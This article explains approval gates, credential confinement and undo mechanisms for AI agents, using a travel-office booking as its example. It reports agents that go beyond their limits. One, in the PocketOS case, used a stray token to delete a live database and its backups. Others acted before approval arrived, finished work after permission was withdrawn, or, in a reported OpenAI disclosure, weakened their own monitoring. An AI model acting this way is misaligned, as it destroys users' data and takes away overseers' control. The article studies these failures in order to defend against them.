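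An approval can also go out of date without anyone interfering. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, simulated five computer systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. Of the approvals that were right when given, 3.4% to 24.7% were wrong eight simulation steps later, depending on the system. The paper then gives each approval a lifetime, estimated by dividing the distance to the limit by the recent rate of change. This cut the share of outdated approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. For example, booking 17 has a hotel limit of 700. If H208 costs 650 and its price has been moving by about 10 an hour, an approval would last five hours. A sudden price jump would make that estimate wrong, so an office that can ask the hotel for its price again should do that instead.

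Sometimes the agent asks for approval but doesn't wait for an answer. In *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a user of Google's Antigravity code editor reports that the agent asked "Shall I proceed?" and edited the file in the same turn. This is one user's report, but the mechanism is simple, since the question was only text and the host ran the tool call that came with it. The same can happen wherever the agent holds the credential for an action.

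### The four conditions of a guarded commit

A log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version Alice saw or which rules applied. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose storing each approval as a structured record in an append-only ledger. A program called the commit adapter compares this record with the pending action and runs the action only if they match. The design is for actions that nobody can cleanly undo, such as publishing an article or, in the travel office, booking a non-refundable room. The adapter checks four conditions:

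1. **The path taken includes the required approval.** A task's plan can branch. A refundable room might go straight to booking, while a non-refundable one has to pass a manager first. A validator works out which approval each route needs, and the adapter compares that with the steps the task actually took. The host supplies the list of steps, never the model, and an approval on a different route doesn't count.
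2. **The policy and the record are fixed.** When the transaction starts, the host notes the version of the policy and the latest entry in the ledger. The reviewer's decision must refer to the same two.
3. **The artifact matches.** The approval contains a hash of the approved change, and the adapter runs the change only if its hash is the same. If H208 becomes H280 after the approval, the hashes differ.
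4. **Any reuse of an earlier decision is justified.** The host may rely on a past approval, or on a rule that approves certain changes automatically, only if it can show that the approval or rule applies to the present case.

A reviewer who edits a proposal creates a new artifact, so the third condition requires separate hashes of the original, the edit and the result. If the manager changes the room type, the host applies the edit itself and records all three hashes. Only the result can be committed, and an auditor can later see what the agent proposed and what the manager changed.

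Under the second condition, the adapter uses the policy from the start of the transaction, so if the office tightens a rule while the manager is deciding, the change won't stop the booking. This keeps the record consistent for an audit, but the booking then resembles the queued action that went ahead under a tighter policy. An office that wants new rules to apply at once should cancel and restart open transactions when the policy changes.

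A single approval has to meet all the conditions. Suppose one manager approves the hotel change at version 5 of booking 17. A colleague then adds a rail ticket, which brings the booking to version 6. A second manager approves the hotel change at version 6 but later withdraws that approval. If a gate checks separately that some approval is still in force and that some approval refers to the current version, it will wrongly allow the change, because the first approval meets one condition and the second meets the other. Santos-Grueiro gives a machine-checked proof that a gate avoids this mistake if it requires one complete justification, provided that the services issuing approvals are honest and no two approvals share an identifier. The mistake has appeared only in test cases built to show it.

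A more ordinary problem arose without staging. Five models each had two approved writes to the same support ticket, and all five sent both writes in one message. The first write raised the ticket's version number, so the approval no longer covered the second. The agent framework LangChain still attempted the second write, but a check at the moment of writing blocked it. If the office expects several changes to one booking, it should have the manager approve them as a single proposal.

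### Reusing an earlier decision

Asking users for approval every time adds to approval fatigue, so most products let them reuse an approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, lists "always allow" buttons and session-long approvals. These avoid many prompts, but they cover actions the user has never seen.

Kodathala and colleagues built a narrower "allow similar" option. When a user ticks it, every argument must keep its approved value except those the permission explicitly allows to change, such as an amount up to a set maximum. Recipients, accounts and file locations can never vary, and the permission expires after a set time or number of uses. The option can still make an attack more likely to succeed. In a simulation, an attacker tried to extend an earlier permission to a new recipient. With a reviewer who approved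 30% of prompts without reading them, this worked 30% of the time without the option and 70% of the time with it, because one careless click also approved the later uses.

Bindschaedler and colleagues allow an approval to be reused only if the policy version is the same and the original reviewer's authority is still valid and high enough for the new case. The facts that the reviewer considered must also match exactly, after a program removes irrelevant differences such as line endings. The host then writes a new approval record that points to the original decision. A reused approval can't be the basis for another, so each one links directly to a decision by a person or to a declared rule.

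Exact matching is safe only if the comparison includes every detail that mattered to the approval. If the office compared hotel, price and policy version but left out the travel dates, an approval for a room in March would also cover one in July.

To see how often such reuse would be possible, the researchers replayed 271,035 records of past work, in date order where the data had dates. The records covered code changes by AI agents, machine translations of Wikipedia articles and suggestions from a writing assistant. At each step, the program could reuse only earlier decisions. A second setting added automatic rules, such as approving code changes that touched only documentation.

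| Work | Records | Reviews avoided by reuse | Reviews avoided by reuse and rules | Avoided reviews where the person had decided differently (reuse and rules) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% | about 38% |

Code changes almost never repeated exactly, so reusing earlier decisions saved little. For writing suggestions, reuse would have skipped most reviews, but people often decided differently the second time they saw the same text. An exact match on the recorded facts therefore doesn't guarantee the same decision. A different decision isn't necessarily an error, since two editors can improve a sentence in different ways.

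The translation rule did worst. It approved short, low-risk passages that passed checks on vocabulary and structure, but the person had decided differently in about 63% of the reviews it skipped. The ledger recorded which rule had approved each passage, so the researchers could trace the extra disagreement to the translation rule. An office could use the same record to find and withdraw a bad rule.

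Two further tests concerned the mechanism itself. In all 252,386 records that included the final text or code, the replay reproduced its hash. The researchers also wrote 999 artificial plans, some with a missing approval, an approval of the wrong type or one that covered only some routes. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one.

These results show that the design is feasible, but not that it leads to better decisions in use, because nobody compared it with an existing approval process or tried to make an agent bypass it. The public data also contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the researchers had to invent it. A valid record shows that somebody with the right authority approved this exact change, but the change may still be a mistake.

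### What the reviewer should see

A hash protects the manager only if the screen shows the change that the hash covers. If the agent writes the summary, the manager may approve a description that differs from the stored action.

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4, showing them either the agent's description of a request or a display generated from the stored request. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly unusual. In one harmful case, the agent described sending a report to the user's boss, but the request also sent a copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved it when shown the description and refused it when shown the display. Across all the harmful requests, the models refused 30% with the description and 98% with the display.

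The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests with the display and none with the description. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test messages, which contained placeholder text that the display revealed and the models treated as suspicious. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The study had no human reviewers, who may overlook details that a model reads, but no reviewer can object to a recipient that the screen leaves out.

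Pimcore, a platform for managing product data and web content, documents a design that keeps the model's wording out of this step. According to Pimcore's *HITL Proposals*, it works as follows:

1. The agent calls a "propose" tool. The server checks the change in a dry run, stores it and returns only an identifier to the model.
2. A review card appears automatically. It loads the stored change and can show the current and proposed values side by side.
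3. If the user approves, the server fetches the stored change again. It rechecks the user's permissions and compares the record's modification date with the one it saved earlier. It then writes the stored values, and the model never has to repeat them.
4. If the user asks for a revision, the agent makes a new proposal. The review screen can send the identifier of the proposal it is showing, and the server refuses the approval if a newer proposal has replaced that one.

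Pimcore's design takes the list of proposed changes shown to the user from the server, because models can drop or invent fields when they copy long data. An agent that proposed changes to 40 products and then listed them from memory could leave one out.

The model can still write a caption for the card, and evidence on whether such text does harm is mixed. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who believes whatever the agent writes. Even with the full display on the screen, harmful requests succeeded 54% of the time when the agent's explanation was also shown, and 5% when it was removed. Removing the explanation made almost no difference for the 15 real models. The office could label the agent's explanation as unverified and hide it until the manager asks for it.

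For booking 17, the manager's screen could contain the following.

| What the manager sees | Where the host gets it |
|---|---|
| Hotel changes from the current one, at 600, to H208 (with its name and town), at 650 | Stored proposal and hotel list |
| Total rises from 1,100 to 1,150; the budget is 1,200 | Calculation from the booking |
| The room is non-refundable | Hotel's reply, with the time |
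| Reason for review: a manager must approve non-refundable rates | The rule that held the proposal |
| An email to the traveller will follow, with its address and text | Outbox |
| The staff member's original request | Task record |
| The agent's reason for choosing H208, marked as unverified | The agent |

The reviewer sees the original request because a list of changes can't show what the agent forgot. If the agent proposes the hotel booking but leaves out the email, every line about the hotel still looks right. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested this with models that reviewed code. Given only the changes, Llama-8B accepted all nine cases in which the agent had left something out, and GPT-4.1 caught 27%. None of the six reviewing models did best with the agent's full record.

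Naming the missing item worked much better, raising GPT-4.1's catch rate on 15 artificial cases from 53% to 100% and Llama-8B's from 7% to 100%. But the researchers already knew what was missing, which a live system would have to detect. For a request with fixed parts, such as "change the hotel and email the traveller", the host can compare the parts with the proposals and flag any part without a matching proposal.

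Layout matters for people as well. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people judged a finished agent run more accurately from a structured view of its steps than from the chat. The advantage was clearest when the error appeared in the structure. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a new display can raise confidence without improving accuracy, so the office should test whether reviewers using its screen catch planted errors.

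### When a reviewer may replace a proposal

A reviewer who can change a proposal can make a good one worse. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, compared two levels of authority for a model reviewer. With broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always became the final decision. With an evidence requirement, the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke a binding rule and that the replacement didn't. Ali applied both levels to the same reviews, so any difference in the results came from the reviewer's authority, not its advice.

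Each task had seven options and two requirements, in order of importance. In the spatial task, each option was a policy at a point on a map of preferences. The reviewer first had to keep the policy close enough to one protected person, and then minimise the total distance to everyone. In the other task, the reviewer had to choose a set of public projects that stayed within a budget and served enough of a protected group, and then maximise the benefit.

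Each proposal was correct, broke a binding rule, or was allowed but not the best. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, reviewed 96 proposals of each kind for each task.

With broad authority, each model replaced the best option with a worse one in 85 of the 96 correct proposals in the spatial task. Most of Mistral's replacements still obeyed the binding rule. Under the evidence requirement, the models changed none of the 96, so the share of best choices was 88.5 percentage points higher. The table gives the share of best choices under the evidence requirement minus the share under broad authority.

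| Task | Reviewer | Correct proposals | Rule-breaking proposals | Allowed but not the best |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spatial | Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial | Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Projects | Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Projects | Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

The evidence requirement can't spoil a correct proposal or improve an allowed one, so the direction of those effects follows from the design, and the experiment measures their size. In the project task, reviewers were good at improving allowed proposals, and the requirement blocked all of those improvements.

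Which limit works better therefore depends on the proposals that reach the reviewer. The overall effect is:

Δ = Σ π_s δ_s

Here π_s is the share of proposals in state *s*, and δ_s is the difference in the table for that state. With Qwen's project figures and equal shares, the sum is:

Δ = ⅓(59.4) + ⅓(−2.1) + ⅓(−51.0) = +2.1 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.2 to +8.3, so the result doesn't clearly favor either limit. With the same equal shares, Mistral's figures give −15.6 points. But equal shares were a design choice. If 80% of proposals were correct, 5% broke a rule and 15% were allowed but not the best, Qwen's figures would give +39.8 points and Mistral's +19.4. If only 20% were correct and 75% were allowed but not the best, Qwen's would give −26.5.

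Ali also had the models review their own proposals for the spatial task. Only 8 of Qwen's 96 proposals were correct. With broad authority, Qwen's reviewer made 7 of those 8 wrong and changed 2 incorrect proposals to the best option. Mistral's reviewer made all 4 of its correct proposals wrong and changed 6 incorrect ones to the best option. Under the evidence requirement, neither reviewer made a correct proposal wrong, but Qwen's corrected only one incorrect proposal and Mistral's corrected none.

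Perhaps the reviewers changed so much because the form always included a prompt for a recommendation. Ali tried a version with an explicit choice to retain the proposal, replace it or escalate it. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept all 48 that it could have improved and 19 of the 48 that broke a rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals and made all of them worse. Neither model escalated any proposals. An escalation option is therefore not a reliable safeguard until tests show that the reviewer uses it.

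The study is limited because both models are small, each reviewed proposals in a table of seven options, and no people took part. The evidence requirement also often adds little, because a host that can confirm that a proposal breaks a rule could usually have found the problem without a reviewer, as it does with the budget. The requirement is more useful when the reviewer notices something the host can confirm but wasn't checking for, such as H208 being closed on the travel dates.

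Another option is to let the reviewer object and leave the revision to the agent. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested this arrangement. A mid-level reviewer from a different model family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, and no correct answers became wrong. When a model reviewed its own work, it wrongly rejected 35% of its correct answers and accuracy didn't clearly improve. The weakest reviewer changed none of the 100 final answers and doubled the number of tokens used.

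In the travel office, a model reviewer could block a proposal when the reviewer cites a fact that the host can confirm. If it is only suggesting another hotel, it could attach the suggestion for the staff member to consider. Ali suggests a similar division but didn't test it. A manager can have wider authority, because choosing between acceptable hotels is part of the job. The manager's edit should still pass the same checks as any other proposal.

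The office also has to decide who may approve a proposal. In Pimcore, normally only the user whose chat produced a proposal can see and approve it, which excludes even administrators. This works when people are checking their own assistant, but not when a manager must consent. For unattended jobs, Pimcore assigns the decision to named people, and the account that made the proposal can't approve it.

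### Keeping the gate outside the agent's reach

Before agents, the person who approved a code change usually also held the credential for merging it. Now an agent may hold that credential while a person reviews the change on another screen. If the agent calls the merge function directly, none of the four conditions is checked.

Bindschaedler and colleagues call the remedy credential confinement, which means that only the commit adapter holds the credential for the irreversible action. They describe several ways to arrange this, which an office can combine. The host can issue the adapter a short-lived credential that works for one transaction, one action and one hash. The network can block the agent from the hotel's booking service, so every request must go through the adapter. The operating system can run the agent's tools where they can't read the credential, and give them a single function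 for requesting the action.

Coding agents often fall short of this. According to the same paper, products such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network, but usually run terminal commands in an environment where the user's credentials are accessible. Pimcore puts its "propose" tools and its direct-write tools in different groups. An agent with only the first group can't write without approval. If an administrator grants both, the agent can skip the proposal and write directly.

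The agent must also be unable to give the approval, edit the rules or change the stored proposal. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. An agent could similarly weaken a gate that runs under its own account, whether it means to bypass the gate or is only trying to finish the task.

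In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a separate device, such as the manager's phone, had no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own computer. But the tests did not include tampering with that display, which is the danger a second device would guard against.

Telling the agent about a withdrawn approval helps, but it can't replace the gate. Santos-Grueiro gave each model 18 tasks and, partway through, changed an approval or a fact the approval depended on. In 36 runs per model without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 without authority and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. In another 36 with a notice, the numbers fell to 1 and 0. If the manager withdraws approval after the agent has sent its request, a notice comes too late, and only a check at the moment the requested change is made can catch the withdrawal.

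A refusal at that point doesn't have to end the task. In another of these tests, agents fixed bugs and published the result to a live system after the owner had secretly withdrawn permission. Three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) published to the live system in all 12 runs when the publishing service didn't check the permission. When it did check, they published to the live system in none of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the agent published instead to a test system, which the owner had approved separately and the instructions named as the fallback. The travel office could name a refundable room as the fallback in case the manager withdraws approval for H208.

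## Committing changes and undoing them

Once the manager has approved H208 for booking 17 and the gate has matched the approval to the change, the host still has to reserve the room, update the office's record and email the traveller. One of these steps can fail after an earlier one has succeeded. Even if every step succeeds, somebody may notice a week later that the hotel is in the wrong town. Either way, the office has to undo work that has already taken effect.

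### Three ways to undo a change

A snapshot is a saved copy of the records at one moment, and restoring it returns all of them to their state at that moment. An inverse action reverses one change and leaves everything else unchanged. Compensation offsets an effect that the office can't erase. In this example, the office can cancel the room at H208 for a fee of 40.

| Method | What the office does for booking 17 | What remains afterwards |
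|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot | Loads last night's copy of the bookings database | Every booking as it was last night, without today's correct changes |
| Apply an inverse action | Sets the hotel in its own record back to the old one, at 600 | All other changes to the booking |
| Compensate | Cancels the room at H208 | A fee of 40 and a cancelled reservation in the hotel's records |

The host has to prepare for an inverse action before it runs the original one. "Set the hotel to H208" doesn't include the old hotel, so the log has to store it. An inverse can also overwrite later changes. If a rail ticket added 60 to a booking's stored total, "subtract 60" still works after somebody else has changed the total, but "set the total back to 1,100" overwrites the other person's change.

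Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) built compensation into a general method in *Sagas*. A long database transaction can hold up everyone else, so they split it into short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits separately. Every step that might need undoing has a compensating transaction, C. If the step after Tⱼ fails, the system works backwards:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Steps are undone in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the office has booked a taxi to room H208, it should cancel the taxi before it cancels the room.

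Compensation can break a rule. After the office cancels H208 and keeps the old hotel, booking 17 costs 1,140 (500 for the flight, 600 for the hotel and 40 for the cancellation fee), which is within the budget of 1,200. If the flight cost 590, the total would be 1,230, which is over budget. A check at that point could not prevent the fee, because the office would already owe it. The host should therefore confirm, before it reserves a room, that the budget would cover the cancellation fee.

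### Why the email leaves last

If the host emails the traveller first and H208 then turns out to be full, the traveller has a message about a hotel with no room for them. A second email can correct the first, but the traveller may already have told a client where to meet.

If the host reserves the room first, a failure costs less. If the office's record then can't be updated because a colleague has just changed the booking, the host cancels the room for 40, and the traveller never hears about it. If the email fails, the hotel change can stand while the host tries again. Sending the email last also lets the host include the hotel's confirmation number.

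No order is completely safe when a task has two irreversible effects. If the office has to email both the traveller and the client, the first message may go out while the second keeps failing. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a program above the tools can't prevent this, because ordinary mail servers and web services have no way to commit together. Their system, Atomix, retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which message went out.

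### Retrying without repeating the effect

Many failures are temporary, so the host should usually retry a step before undoing the others. But a request that times out may still have succeeded, and repeating it could book a second room.

An idempotency key prevents retries from booking the same room twice. The host creates a unique key for each intended action, saves it in the log and sends the same key with every attempt. A second room is a separate action and needs its own key. The hotel's system stores the key with the result of the first successful request. If the key arrives again, the system returns the stored result without making another booking. If the hotel doesn't accept keys, the host should look for an existing reservation before trying again.

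In a simple simulated workload, Mohammadi and colleagues delivered 30% of calls twice. Atomix, which uses these keys, finished every run cleanly, compared with 17% of runs with compensation alone and 12% with no protection. They also crashed the program 50 times at each of four points around a database write and found no duplicates. In the 100 crashes before the write, it never happened, so a restarted host still has to check for unfinished work. The crash tests used one program with a local database, and Atomix doesn't guarantee the same protection across several machines.

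An ambiguous reply can cause retries even when nothing has failed. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes repeatedly deleting a disk at the cloud company Railway. The reply was "deleted", but the disk stayed in the list because Railway keeps deleted disks for 48 hours. The extra requests did no harm because deleting a disk twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but repeating a payment could charge someone twice.

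### How Atomix commits or aborts a task

Atomix puts an adapter, a small piece of code, in front of each tool. The adapter identifies the records a call touches and the class of its effect, and it supplies an idempotency key and any compensating action. A task then goes through four steps:

1. Atomix records everything the agent reads and every effect it requests. Reservations take place immediately. Holdable changes and emails wait, and the agent gets a reply that they are staged or queued.
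2. When all the calls have returned, the host seals the task, which closes this list. If anything tries to add to it later, Atomix aborts the task.
3. The task waits until earlier work on the same records has finished.
4. Atomix either commits the task or aborts it.

The waiting rule gives each task T a number, e(T), for its place in the order. Each record r has a marker called a frontier. If R(T) is the set of records on the task's list, T may commit only if:

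frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

The host may move a record's frontier up to a number only after every lower-numbered task that touches the record has committed or aborted.

Suppose that in task 41 a colleague adds a rail ticket to booking 17, and in task 42 the agent changes the hotel on the same booking. Task 42 can't commit until task 41 has finished. If task 41 aborts, task 42 can go ahead. If task 41 commits, the booking's version has changed since the agent read it, so Atomix aborts task 42 and retries it with the new record. A task on booking 23 doesn't have to wait for either one.

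At commit, Atomix applies the staged changes, treats the reservation as final and sends the email. If it aborts, it discards the staged changes and the email, then cancels the reservation. It also labels anything it couldn't undo. In 600 trials with a 30% rate of failed compensations, these labels matched the true state every time. With the labelling switched off, the system wrongly reported 36 trials as clean.

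Atomix doesn't check whether a change makes sense. In one test it committed all 22 invalid changes, but it committed none after the researchers added a check that ran just before commit. The travel office could add its budget check at the same point.

### How well Atomix recovers from faults

Mohammadi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, an older model, on customer-service tasks in τ-bench's simulated shop while making tool calls fail at random. A clean success meant finishing the task with no leftover effects, duplicates or failed compensations. Each condition with faults used 30 tasks, and the condition without faults used 10.

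| Method | No faults | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Return to a saved point and replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Reserve first, then confirm or cancel | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| Compensation alone | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| Lock, log and roll back | 60% | 33% | 3% |
| Atomix without frontiers | 60% | 30% | 3% |
| Version check and retry | 60% | 23% | 7% |
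| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

At the 30% fault rate, Atomix and replay effectively tied, succeeding on 17 and 16 tasks. Both did far better than the other methods, which succeeded on 0–7% of tasks. These low scores are not very surprising, because a task with ten calls has only a 0.7¹⁰ chance, or about 3%, of avoiding every fault, so a method that recovers poorly will almost always fail.

Atomix's advantage depends on the kind of fault and the kind of task. When faults came in bursts, as they might during an outage, Atomix succeeded on 67% of tasks and an agent with no protection on 60%. On WebArena, a set of website tasks, the lock-and-rollback method reached 48% at the 30% fault rate, compared with 57% for Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods, so the results aren't a ranking of commercial products.

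In a separate test, four agents competed for the same shop orders, with some trying to cancel an order while others changed its address. Without protection, an average of 4.97 conflicting changes got through per run. Locking the order during each call only reduced the average to 4.91, because an agent releases the lock while it plans its next step. Atomix let none through in 100 runs and added no measurable waiting time.

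Two older methods also let no conflicts through. Locking the order for the whole task made agents wait an average of 112 milliseconds, and 45 milliseconds even when they were working on different orders. Version checks caused no waiting, but in a variant with a real model they rejected three changes per run with four agents and seven with eight. Atomix also abandons and retries work based on outdated records, so it may differ less from version checks than these counts suggest.

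In a simulation that combined faults, competing agents and confirmation messages, Atomix finished 65% of runs cleanly at a 30% fault rate. Three older methods reached 62–63%, and the rest 17–25%. Atomix's advantage over the best alternatives is therefore mostly practical. Agents wait less than they do with whole-task locks, and each tool needs less code than it does with reserving and confirming.

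### What 0 wrong emails in 500 trials can establish

The email test used a real message service and aborted tasks for five reasons: a tool failure, a timeout, an outdated read, a rejected check and the choice of a different plan. The researchers ran each method 100 times for each reason and counted the emails that went out although the task had failed.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---:|
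| Atomix | 0 |
| Reserve first, then confirm or cancel | 0 |
| Lock, log and roll back | 0 |
| Return to a saved point and replay | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails it should have sent, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking everything. Compensation failed for four of the five reasons, because the email had already gone out by the time the system started undoing the task. The test also separates Atomix from replay, which had matched it on the shop tasks, because replay reruns some calls that send emails.

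Zero in 500 doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of sending a wrong email and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing none in 500 is then (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. A two-sided 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 2.5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/500) ≈ 0.0074

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 0.74%, or about seven wrong emails in 1,000 aborted tasks.

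That limit holds only for conditions like those in the test, including a correct class for the email. With the wrong class, the observed rate was 60%. In another test, adapters that mistakenly listed too few records let through 66 rule violations in 200 trials, while those that listed too many let through none and only made tasks wait more. A developer who isn't sure what a tool touches should therefore list too many records rather than too few, and treat a tool of unknown class as irreversible.

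### Undoing work from a log

Atomix needs the host to number tasks and move frontiers. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is easier to add to an existing agent. RAC logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC first retries it, then uses a language model to find an alternative tool. If neither works, it uses the log to compensate for every completed call in reverse order. The agent then receives a summary of what happened and decides what to do next.

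To do this, RAC needs a record that "cancel flight" compensates for "book flight", and that the cancellation needs the confirmation number from the booking. Developers can supply these pairs in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to infer them.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, an agent whose prompt explained how to recover, and SagaLLM, an earlier system by Chang and Geng that plans a task and its compensations in advance. They wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the number of successful runs.

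| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book three flights when the third booking always fails, then cancel the first two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The third task is the closest to the travel office's problem. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.4, no system, including RAC, solved it in any of the three runs, but the plain agent now handled the permanent machine failures every time. Three runs per task are too few to tell how much RAC helps a stronger model.

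On five scheduling and logistics tasks whose instructions described the possible failures, RAC used 9,000–33,000 tokens per task, compared with 52,000–250,000 for SagaLLM. The plain agent also solved all five, using 3,000–24,000 tokens, so these tasks didn't need a recovery system. SagaLLM's published code didn't run, so the comparison uses a version that Perera and colleagues repaired.

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this so that a harmless action, such as printing text on a screen, wouldn't stop every task. But an email has no compensation either, so RAC would send it immediately and then skip it when undoing the task. RAC also undoes everything, so if H208 were full, it might cancel a good flight booking. The office would need to hold emails separately and mark which steps belong together.

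The data-analysis agent in *Agentic Transaction* has little to undo, because it discards failed attempts and retries each step up to twice. On all 104 KramaBench tasks, it scored 74.6 with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and Claude Code scored 64.0 with the same model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the agent scored 77.4 and Claude Code 74.2, a smaller gap, and the agent cost an average of $0.61 per task compared with $0.12 for Claude Code.

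Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain. In the subject area where the transactional agent scored 90.0, the majority answer from three Claude Code runs scored only 75.2, even though the runs used more tokens per task (1.12 million compared with 444,000).

### The PocketOS deletion

An agent that bypasses these controls can destroy the records needed to undo a change. In one well-known case, which the AI Incident Database dates to 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for managing car-rental reservations and customers.

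Crane, the founder, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk at Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request, which deleted the live database in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data.

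The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The model generated this explanation after the event, so it is weaker evidence than the request, which both Crane and Railway published.

Before the data was recovered, Crane wrote that the volume's backups had gone too and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Many readers know only this version. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion also applied to the backups and made them look unavailable on Railway's screens, but Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had recovered the database and the customer had all its data back.

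Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway and Crane both confirmed the recovery. It took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in contact with Crane, two days after the deletion. Railway is the best source on the backups because only its staff could see the storage. It had an obvious interest in reassuring customers, but Crane's confirmation makes its account of the recovery credible. The published accounts don't establish which copy of the data Railway used.

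PocketOS was lucky that Railway had a copy that PocketOS couldn't see. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deleting a volume through the API was immediate and permanent, while a deletion through the website could be reversed for 48 hours.

After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and to the deletion of backups. Users can now undo these previously irreversible actions during that time. But when muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* in May after replacing a volume, the reply was that the delay covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones, and that customers have to switch on backups themselves.

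### Why backups need separate credentials

The token in the PocketOS case gave access to everything in the account, so a single request could reach both the database and its backups. A narrower token would have stopped this request, but an office can't rely on every token being narrow. Backups are safer if no credential that the agent might find can delete them.

Storing the copy elsewhere helps, but its safety also depends on who can delete it there. According to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, wiping a volume deletes its backups, so the guide recommends exporting the database every night to a storage bucket, either in the same Railway project or outside Railway. A copy in either bucket would have survived the agent's request, which deleted a volume and its backups. But an account-wide token could presumably delete a bucket in the same account with another request, so a bucket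 with a different login is safer.

The backup program also needs permissions that let it add copies but not delete them, so that a stolen or misused credential can't destroy the old ones. Railway's guide suggests having the program remove old copies to save space, but that would require permission to delete. The office could instead give that job to a separate account that the agent's computer never uses.

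Keeping a backup with a second provider protects against errors by the first. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a 2024 case, not involving AI, in which Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund managing $124 billion. Copies in a second region didn't help, because the deletion reached them too. The fund recovered because it kept a backup with another company.

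Agents have confused live data with test data in other cases besides PocketOS. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had made the same mistake and that backups saved only part of the data. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes an agent that deleted 87 tables after someone asked it to change one field. The settings pointed to the live database, and the tool's error message included the option that would override the warning about data loss. Prisma's tool now blocks agents from running its most destructive commands until a person consents.

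These cases don't show how often agents delete data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells data-security products, and the count has no total to compare it with.

An agent can cause more damage when it tries to repair its own mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. The host should therefore undo changes itself, using the identifiers in its log, and treat any repair the agent suggests as a new proposal.

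### What restoring an old snapshot erases

A good backup can still do damage if the office restores it carelessly. Suppose the office takes a snapshot at 09:00 and the following happens during the day:

| Time | Event | After restoring the 09:00 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent moves booking 17 to a hotel in the wrong town | The error disappears from the office's database |
| 11:00 | A colleague adds a rail ticket to booking 17 | The ticket disappears from the database, but the rail company has still sold it |
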